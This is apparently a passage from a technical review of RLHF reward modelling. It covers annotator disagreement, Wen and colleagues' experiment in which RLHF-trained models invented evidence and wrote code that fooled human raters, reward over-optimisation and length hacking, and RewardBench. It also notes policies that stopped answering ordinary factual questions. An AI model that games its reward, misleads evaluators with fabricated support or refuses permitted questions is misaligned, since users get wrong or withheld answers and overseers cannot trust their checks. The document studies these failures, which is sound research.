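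The new method did better than the ordinary algorithms in 32 of 36 comparisons and worse in four. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO, which had trained badly on HelpSteer2. On that dataset, ordinary SimPO cut Llama 3 8B's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% before training to 12.3%. Reliability weighting raised it to 25.6%, still below the rate before training. With DPO on MultiPref, Llama's Arena-Hard score rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while the score of the other base model, Qwen2.5 7B, fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

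Most of the benefit seems to come from relabelling and dropping pairs. In the Llama run with DPO on MultiPref, the training weights alone gave 42.5% on Arena-Hard, slightly below ordinary DPO, while the reliability estimates alone gave 45.4%. Those estimates also raised the share of pairs removed as ties from 12% to 29%. Simply removing the pairs on which annotators had reported low confidence gave 45.2%, about half of the full gain, but helped less on AlpacaEval 2.

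Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two datasets and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and trained only small add-on weights. Their HelpSteer2 results have a more serious weakness because that dataset doesn't identify its annotators. The researchers instead treated each position in the list of ratings as one person, which gave them six "annotators" for a project that employed about 1,000. They found consistent differences between the positions, but a position's reliability score may combine the work of hundreds of people.

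### Error or information

The method assumes that each pair has a true answer. Huang and colleagues call this a statistical device and say they do not mean to force one correct answer on every question. But the method gives annotators high scores for choosing the answers that the other annotators' votes make likely. It can therefore treat a consistent minority preference as carelessness, much as the Bradley–Terry model does.

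Whether that matters depends on why people disagree. Huang and colleagues point to differences in ability, attention and cultural background, as well as ambiguous prompts. The HelpSteer papers add evidence of other causes. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm preferences, with scores peaking near −2 and +2, while scores from Translated's annotators clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that one vendor had trained its workers to be decisive, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier and produced more similar responses. If they are right about the training, some of the variation comes from how vendors train annotators rather than from carelessness or personal taste.

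The order of the responses may matter too. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of items and the first in 36.5%. Either the later response made a stronger impression, or stronger models happened to write more of the second responses.

The HelpSteer2 team tolerated differences of up to two points between annotators' ratings, partly because annotators can understand the task and still have different preferences. Lambert lists whether such disagreement is noise or signal among the field's open problems.

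A team could get part of the answer by showing annotators some pairs again weeks later. Careless annotators would often contradict themselves, while those with a settled taste would mostly repeat their choice. The team would need to record a stable ID for each annotator, which is easy. Until it has this evidence, it can at least collect judgements of fact separately from judgements of taste, in line with Coyne's proposal to split up annotation.

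### Pairs on which everyone agrees

High agreement among annotators may also mean that the comparisons were easy. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair changes the reward model in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong response. If the model already scores the better response three points higher, that probability is 5%. If the gap is 0.2, the probability is 45%, and the pair has about nine times as much effect. Annotators agree most readily when one response is plainly bad, and a reasonable reward model will often already score that response much lower.

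HelpSteer3-Preference allows a rough test of whether higher annotator agreement produces a better reward model. Annotators agreed most on its code subset (κ of 0.897) and least on its multilingual subset (0.857). On RM-Bench, a reward model trained only on the code subset scored 73.5, while one trained only on the multilingual subset scored 82.4. On the hard pairs, where the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted, they scored 52.2 and 80.0. The code model did better on JudgeBench, scoring 72.0 to the multilingual model's 69.4.

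The subsets differ in too many other ways to attribute the better results to lower agreement. The code annotators, for instance, were told to value comments and coding style, which matter in real software but not in tests of correctness. The reward model trained on the three English subsets also produced a much better policy than the multilingual one. Its policy scored 87.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 69.8% for the other. Still, ranking the subsets by agreement would have given a buyer little help in choosing which to use. Buying all of them would not have removed the need to choose, because a standard reward model trained on all the subsets together scored 78.5 on RM-Bench and 68.9 on JudgeBench, below the best specialised model on each.

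### Annotators who ask a chatbot

The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines allowed annotators to check facts with a search engine but not to use language models or copy their output. Both vendors took steps to enforce this. Agreement between annotators is a poor way to detect violations. If three of five annotators paste a pair into the same chatbot, they will probably give similar ratings, and a rule that keeps the three closest ratings may then discard those of the two people who read the responses. Requiring written justifications offers limited protection, since a chatbot can write those too.

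Labels from a chatbot also pass its preferences on to the reward model. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included judgements by GPT-4. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on difficult RewardBench pairs where people had decided the right answer, but Skywork led by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had decided it. Skywork had probably learned to predict GPT-4's preferences. Its developers had disclosed the source of that data, but a buyer who pays for human judgement gets no such warning if the annotators secretly use a chatbot.

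## An experiment in which raters approved more wrong answers

Even annotators who do all their own reading miss some errors. A reward model trained on their judgements will also reward those errors, so the policy may produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They chose two tasks with known answers, so they could count how often people approved a wrong response.

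### Two tasks with known answers

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was correct. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

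Wen and colleagues started from two models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. After SFT, they trained the models with PPO, using three rewards. For the questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages, and a general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers.

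For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot, their evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63), and more strongly than the full set of tests did (0.49).

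People then judged responses from before and after PPO without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers from Upwork judged the answers to the questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes per response. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per response and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts, and the researchers had already removed careless or dishonest candidates.

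| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three runs. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so the rises of about 24 points for questions and 18 for programs can't be due to the model failing different problems. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

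The evaluators had not become lazier, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each run. However, the programming result rests on only ten people, and its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The researchers also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Accuracy then rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong responses rose much less. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that a symptom alone does not identify the mechanism behind a misleading score. This control helps identify the mechanism here, because it suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than PPO by itself, caused most of the trouble.

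### What the persuasive errors looked like

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after PPO, but the evidence it invented after PPO was more believable. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. It also quoted real parts of a passage, but the quotes did not support its answer. Before PPO, an argument might start by supporting answer A and end by supporting B. After PPO, the arguments were more consistent, and their mistakes about cause and effect were subtler.

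The later programs were harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests. For one problem, the earlier program failed the evaluator's first test. The later one passed all four of the evaluator's tests, so the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The later programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

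This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Similar probes had almost perfectly detected flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but this one did little better than chance.

### The missing passage

Wen and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which is listed in the conference's 2026 programme. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model for the questions received the passage. Each model scored an argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward the argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

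The policy also received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, because the code cut off the rest. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question, and a policy can hardly learn to answer correctly from such passages. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their policies gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

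They then switched to Llama 3.1, which can take longer texts, gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the policy, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the earlier fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or its prompts.

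This is strong evidence that the question-answering result does not represent ordinary RLHF. But Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still be unusually convincing when it is wrong, and only a test with human evaluators could show whether it is.

Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the challenge on the forum LessWrong. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They added that popular training software often truncates text, and that they never rewarded deception as such. Their own evaluators did have the passage, which weakens the first defence. Readers of the paper also could not easily have known that the passage was withheld from the reward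 model. An appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, and the policy did receive part of it.

The programming result holds up better. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

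### What carries over to commercial models

The figures of 24 and 18 points are poor estimates for any commercial model, even one from 2024. A company training a model to answer questions about documents would normally give its reward model the documents. Many developers now reward code for passing a proper set of tests, which is closer to Wen's control than to the two easy tests.

The time limit probably raised the error rates too. Reading a 5,000-token passage normally takes about a quarter of an hour, so evaluators with three minutes could only search it for supporting evidence. Some real feedback is given even faster, as Chatbot Arena users may spend only a minute on a comparison. The experiment used one time limit and one level of skill per task, so its results don't show how quickly the problem shrinks with more time or skill.

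A larger, stronger model can more often get rewarded for being right, as the run with Llama 3.1 suggests, but its mistakes may also be harder to spot. The experiment does show that raters' approval can rise even if accuracy doesn't, when the reward favours answers that look right to a hurried person and the policy has no easy way to find correct ones.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluators' top rating, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements also became more common on a test set in a marketplace setting. The paper measured misleading language but did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers.

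### Confident wording

Part of the problem exists before any reinforcement learning. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models had hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. Crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, other crowdworkers rated their overall quality, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300. The table shows how many responses each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

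| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious responses, which actually had the fewest, and the fewest in the authoritative ones, which had the most. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues admit their labels are not strictly unbiased, but a gap of 2.2% to 24.6% is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

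People also gave higher quality ratings to responses that sounded more assertive (a correlation of 0.68). In a separate experiment on 900 responses, refusals lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such ratings may therefore learn to favour confidence over accuracy. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, did sound more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings, but the models differed in other ways and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

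### Remedies and their costs

Giving raters more time could help, but it would add many hours of work. If three people each spent fifteen minutes on a QuALITY argument, the work would take fifteen times as long as one three-minute check. For the 8,525 arguments used to train Wen's task-specific reward model, that means about 6,400 hours instead of about 430. Longer checks also help only if the reward model gets the information that people relied on. That reward model was trained on verdicts from people with no time limit, and it still learned to reward bad arguments.

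Hosking's team found many more errors than the crowdworkers did, which suggests that expertise helps, but a screening test is a poor substitute for it. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers rechecked 108 annotations from crowdworkers, some of whom had passed a qualification task, and judged only 45.3% correct, about the same as for language models. Human quality control can also miss errors. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes a recheck of 100 annotations of research papers that had already been through it, and 26% were still wrong.

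With an itemised rubric, annotators judge each kind of error separately, but they still have to work out which claims are false. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 per pair for itemised ratings, twice the price of an overall rating. The crowdworkers in the table above were already answering a separate question about factual accuracy, with instructions to check Wikipedia or Google. Their general impression of a response also affected their answers. When the researchers showed them a response to a different prompt, they marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance.

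Model-written critiques cost little to produce and might help raters catch errors, but raters may trust them too much. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged whether sentences were factually correct. When they saw an AI assistant's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the assistant had got wrong. Showing raters a debate between models, or search results alone, neither helped nor hurt, possibly because they ignored this material. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of the same over-reliance and suggests collecting human and AI labels separately, then combining them.

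Teams can also have people review only what a model flags. For *Counsel* (2026), annotators checked model judges' criticisms of AI agents' work, but only for runs in which a judge had reported at least one error. This saves a lot of reading, but nobody looks at runs in which the judges missed every error, so errors that persuade the judges would tend to go unreviewed.

Automatic checking has the best evidence, since Wen's control improved accuracy with far less harm to people's judgement. But someone has to write the answers or tests first, and the check covers only those. In the question-answering control, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the explanations stayed unconvincing and many evaluators said they were unsure. A right answer can also come with bad reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) examined responses that had passed as correct but looked suspect, and human checkers found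 reasoning errors or hallucinations in 95.8% of a sample. Reward models caught more of these when they had more reference material, which is consistent with what happened when Wen's reward model received the passage.

Many tasks still have no reliable check of these kinds. A program can confirm that a quotation in a summary is genuine, but not that the summary kept what mattered. Tests can show that code works on the cases somebody thought of, but they reveal little about whether another engineer could maintain it. Advice on a legal dispute or an unusual illness may take an expert hours to assess, and the outcome may never show whether the advice was good. Checking every claim in a long research report could take longer than writing it.

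## An experiment on training too hard against a reward model

When a task has no reliable check, a developer has to train against a reward model and stop before the policy has learned too many of the reward model's mistakes. To find the right stopping point, people would have to judge responses from many stages of training. The differences between stages are small, so measuring them accurately would take a great many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the people with a model.

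### A model in place of people

The researchers treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of a response, and called this model the gold model. For each pair of responses, it labeled the one it scored higher as better. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

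Next, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. They scored the results with the gold model but did not use it for selection or training. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Gao and colleagues plotted both scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from the number of responses drawn:

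KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. They found that these curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The starting model's average score is set to zero. The coefficient α describes how fast quality improves early on, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both must be fitted separately for each method.

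Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n (these numbers are invented).

| d | KL | Responses drawn (n) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. Drawing either six responses or 22,000 gives three quarters of this maximum, but drawing 22,000 takes thousands of times as much computation and produces far higher proxy scores.

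The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because it can't hold for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are also invented values, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and falls to 1.23 by d = 4.

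PPO moves much further from the starting model than the other method does for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. The same d therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

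### Larger proxies and more labels

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, while β shrank as the proxies grew. Each doubling in size gave a roughly similar improvement.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 gave a substantially better score.

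The researchers also tried a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters. It gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This suggests that the larger policy did not exploit the proxy's errors much more, though the researchers tested only two policy sizes. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

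Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data quantity. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, and each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but M and √M fitted much worse.

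### Why the gold score falls

Part of the explanation is ordinary luck. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error. The response with the highest proxy score has probably won partly because its error was large and positive. If the gold scores and the errors are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then

expected gold score = proxy score × variance of gold scores / (variance of gold scores + variance of errors)

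With equal variances, a response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of only 1, so half of the apparent gain is error. But the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score, so this kind of error can make the gains smaller than they appear without making the responses worse.

Quality falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy changes. The proxy was trained on responses that the starting model typically writes. If it learned to reward length in those responses, it may keep doing so for answers far longer than any in its training data, where it had no examples to correct the error. Optimisation moves the policy towards such responses. Gao and colleagues think that this accounts for most of β, while random error mainly lowers α. Their experiment doesn't separate the two effects directly, but the explanation fits the curves.

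One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of a hundred, it was a response about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single prompt are noisy, and the gold score later recovered, so the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

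The problem also affects DPO. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as consistent across alignment methods and notes that it can begin before the first pass through the data is complete.

### How much of the gain was length

Length is the best-studied feature of this kind. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions and answers) and RLCD (conversations). They grouped responses from before and after PPO by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. Any remaining gain in reward came from the shift towards longer responses.

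They also replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. The win rates in the table are against the model before PPO.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
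| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as a model trained on thousands of preferences. The higher share for Stack may partly reflect a length limit, since responses there were already close to the limit before training.

The win rates were judged by language models imitating annotators, which may be biased towards long answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the results, though. When the researchers picked the longest of eight responses from the original model, the win rates were only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these responses were longer than those from the model trained on length. The length reward also did worse on both datasets without a KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by adding description. Some of the extra length may therefore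 have been useful.

The reward models exaggerated a mild preference for longer responses in the training data. The longer response won in only 56% to 63% of the training pairs, but the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt was 0.55 to 0.72. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer response.

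### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite responses to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair of responses, with 100 pairs per feature. Reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used preference collection, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

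For lists, the rate was only about 15%, because people liked lists too. The reward models chose the flattering response about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. Language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time, which matters to any team that uses such judges to check its finished model.

The features that a policy learns to exploit depend on its reward model. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies against two proxies of almost equal accuracy, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. They measured how much of the rise in proxy score was not matched by the gold score. Formatting accounted for 35% of this excess when a Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, but never more than 4% under the Llama proxy. A developer therefore can't rely on a standard list of exploited features, or use a proxy's accuracy on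 test pairs to predict which ones a policy will exploit.

### Penalties and early stopping

The usual protection is the KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that its effect was similar to stopping training earlier. At any given distance from the starting model, a policy trained with the penalty had about the same gold score as one trained without it. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

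Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, eliminated over-optimisation with the penalty alone by setting its coefficient to 0.2. This also removed a significant part of the gain, as one would expect from stopping too soon.

In the more recent experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues, gold scores levelled off under a KL penalty and hardly fell. The researchers credit the penalty, and the gold score dropped slightly more in an exploratory run with a weaker one. But the proxy scores kept rising, and by the end 41% to 66% of their gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600, so almost none of the later gain in proxy score reflected real improvement.

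To stop at the peak, a team needs some measure of quality other than the proxy score. It could have people judge a sample of responses at intervals, but a small sample won't locate the peak exactly, because the curve is flat near its top. In the invented best-of-n example, stopping anywhere between d = 1.5 and d = 2.5 gives at least 94% of the best gain, so a team that misses the exact peak loses little as long as it notices the decline reasonably soon.

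Aouad and colleagues suggest setting the limit on KL divergence according to the amount of preference data. In their theory, the useful limit grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data would justify at most about ten times as many draws in best-of-n. They have not yet tested this with human preferences or by training a policy.

An average quality score can also hide serious damage. Wang, Du and colleagues asked their models about invented studies, laws and companies. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy made up details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 83% and 95% for the models before reinforcement learning. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did this much less often, but they also stopped answering ordinary factual questions, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The Llama policy trained against the Llama proxy left 98%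 of such questions unanswered, and its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. The gold score barely reflected this, because the prompts used to track it rarely included such questions.

### Several reward models at once

If a high score is partly luck, a second reward model may score the same response lower. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing the order of the data and the random starting values of the scoring layer each time. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

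Suppose five reward models score two responses. The first response gets 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, while the second gets 1.2 from every model. The first has the higher average, 1.4, only because of the 3.0, which is probably a mistake. Ranking the responses by their lowest score favors the second. So does subtracting half the variance from each average, which reduces the first response's score to about 1.08 and leaves the second's at 1.2.

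Coste and colleagues tested this with a gold model and, in some runs, reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, the two cautious methods did not over-optimise. Their final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when trained on clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Plain averaging still over-optimised with noisy labels. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large.

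Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that uses less, in which one model has three scoring layers. This version reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models and needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

An ensemble can only catch errors on which its members differ. If the training data favours lists, five reward models trained on it will probably all favour lists, and the variance in their scores will be small. Using different base models might help, but when Wang, Du and colleagues tried an ensemble from different model families, judges rated the resulting responses lower. The evidence for ensembles is therefore strongest for random errors, which more data can also reduce.

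### Correcting for length and style

Singhal and colleagues tried several corrections for length, but none worked on all three of their datasets. When they subtracted points for length, training failed on two datasets because the reward did not rise. On the third, the new policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. They also balanced the training pairs so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. This worked very well on Stack, where responses became shorter than before PPO and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, however, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing.

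Wang, Du and colleagues likewise report that a length penalty lowered judged quality. Length was associated with only 14% to 30% of the excess in their proxy scores, so removing all of its influence would have left most of the excess. For their Qwen policies, the gold score also rose slightly with length, so a penalty would have discouraged some real improvements.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward model itself. They took rejected responses, added one of the unwanted features to each, and trained the reward model to keep scoring them below the chosen ones. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For lists and flattery, it rose by about four or five points, because the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did, and the training pushed them too far the other way. Scores on RewardBench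 stayed about the same. The researchers did not train a policy against the corrected models, so it is unclear whether the correction would still work under optimisation.

A team should therefore measure what people want before deciding that a feature is a bias. Fixing the habits it knows about will still leave others.

### Fresh labels on current responses

Since the proxy goes wrong on responses unlike those it learned from, the most direct remedy is to collect labels on the new responses and retrain it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, then

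gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α at 1, β at 0.5 and d at 4, a single run gives 1.23. Four rounds of distance 1 give 1 each, or 4 in total, if the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances add up. The formula also predicts that splitting the run into rounds does not help with the errors that lower α.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a small policy and a gold model that labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. Over-optimisation shrank as the reward models improved, but some remained after the fourth round in every version. Most versions gained little after the third round. Retraining on labels from all the rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones.

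They also had to decide which model to start each round from. Restarting from the SFT model was reliable but discarded the earlier policy training. Continuing from the latest policy kept that training, but policies that had learned bad behavior in an early round often failed to recover.

Fresh labels address the cause more directly than the other remedies, and they can reveal habits that nobody thought to look for. Collecting them is slow, because people have to judge a new batch before each round can start. A team with a fixed labelling budget probably does better to save some of it for later rounds than to spend it all on the starting model's responses.

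### What the gold model leaves out

All of these remedies were judged by another model's score. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but they acknowledge that they could not measure the gap between the gold model and people. InstructGPT's reward models matched only about 72% of annotators' choices.

For example, with 30,000 draws for the riddle, the proxy picked an answer about a pothole that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so by the experiment's own standard the extra draws had improved the answer.

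The experiment also leaves out the annotators' mistakes. If annotators tend to approve confident errors, as Wen's evaluators did, a gold model trained on their choices will probably reward those errors. A proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would then show no over-optimisation, however misleading the policy became.

The gold model and the proxies in the original experiment were also built on GPT-3, so they may have shared errors that made the gap look smaller than it was. Later researchers have removed some of these limitations. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from a different family and tested noisy labels. Wang, Du and colleagues checked their gold model against independent judge models, which agreed with it on about 86% of pairs. The general pattern of diminishing returns has held up, but the exact peaks and thresholds differ between set-ups, so a developer can't copy them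 from one to another.

A fixed model also gives the hundredth flattering reply the same score as the first, but people may tire of a style they once liked, or grow to depend on it. Studying these changes requires real users, such as those whose heart reactions Meta used in training.

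## RewardBench: testing a reward model before using it

Gao and colleagues could tell when their proxy reward models went wrong by comparing them with a gold model. Developers have no gold model, and if they discover a bad reward model only after training a policy on it, they have already paid for the training run. They usually test a reward model beforehand by measuring its accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs that it ranks correctly.

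Early tests of reward models used pairs of responses left over from training data. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) point out that disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on such pairs to between 60% and 70%. They built *RewardBench* from pairs in which one response is better for a verifiable reason, such as working code against code with a bug. Most pairs came from existing tests of chatbots, coding and safety. The best of more than 80 models scored 89.0, compared with 50 for guessing.

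Developers soon raised the top score to 95.0, but some of the high scores were suspect. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that 4,957 pairs in the Skywork preference collection overlapped with RewardBench's prompts until the collection's developers removed them. A Stanford laboratory now lists the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from each other (AIMS, *RewardBench*). It does not list the second version as saturated (AIMS, *RewardBench 2*).

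### Four responses instead of two

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about 70% of its prompts from people's unpublished conversations with chatbots, and excludes any prompt that appears in any of twenty common tests of finished models. If a reward model and the policy it trains are tested on the same questions, a high score for one is weak evidence of how well the other will do on new questions.

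Most items have one good response and three bad ones. The reward model gets credit only if it scores the good one highest, so random guessing would get about 25% of these items right.

| Domain | Prompts | What the good response does | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Programs, then by hand |
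| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote among models' answers, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as it should | Rubrics, then by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | They checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several right answers | By hand |

The researchers produced many of the bad responses by telling a model to add subtle errors or by giving it a slightly different question. For instruction following, all four responses to a prompt came from the same model, so that differences in general quality between models would not reveal which response was correct.

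Ties differs from the other domains in that its prompts have several right answers. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so "red" and "green" are equally good. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one prompt in Ties counts almost five times as much as one in Focus.

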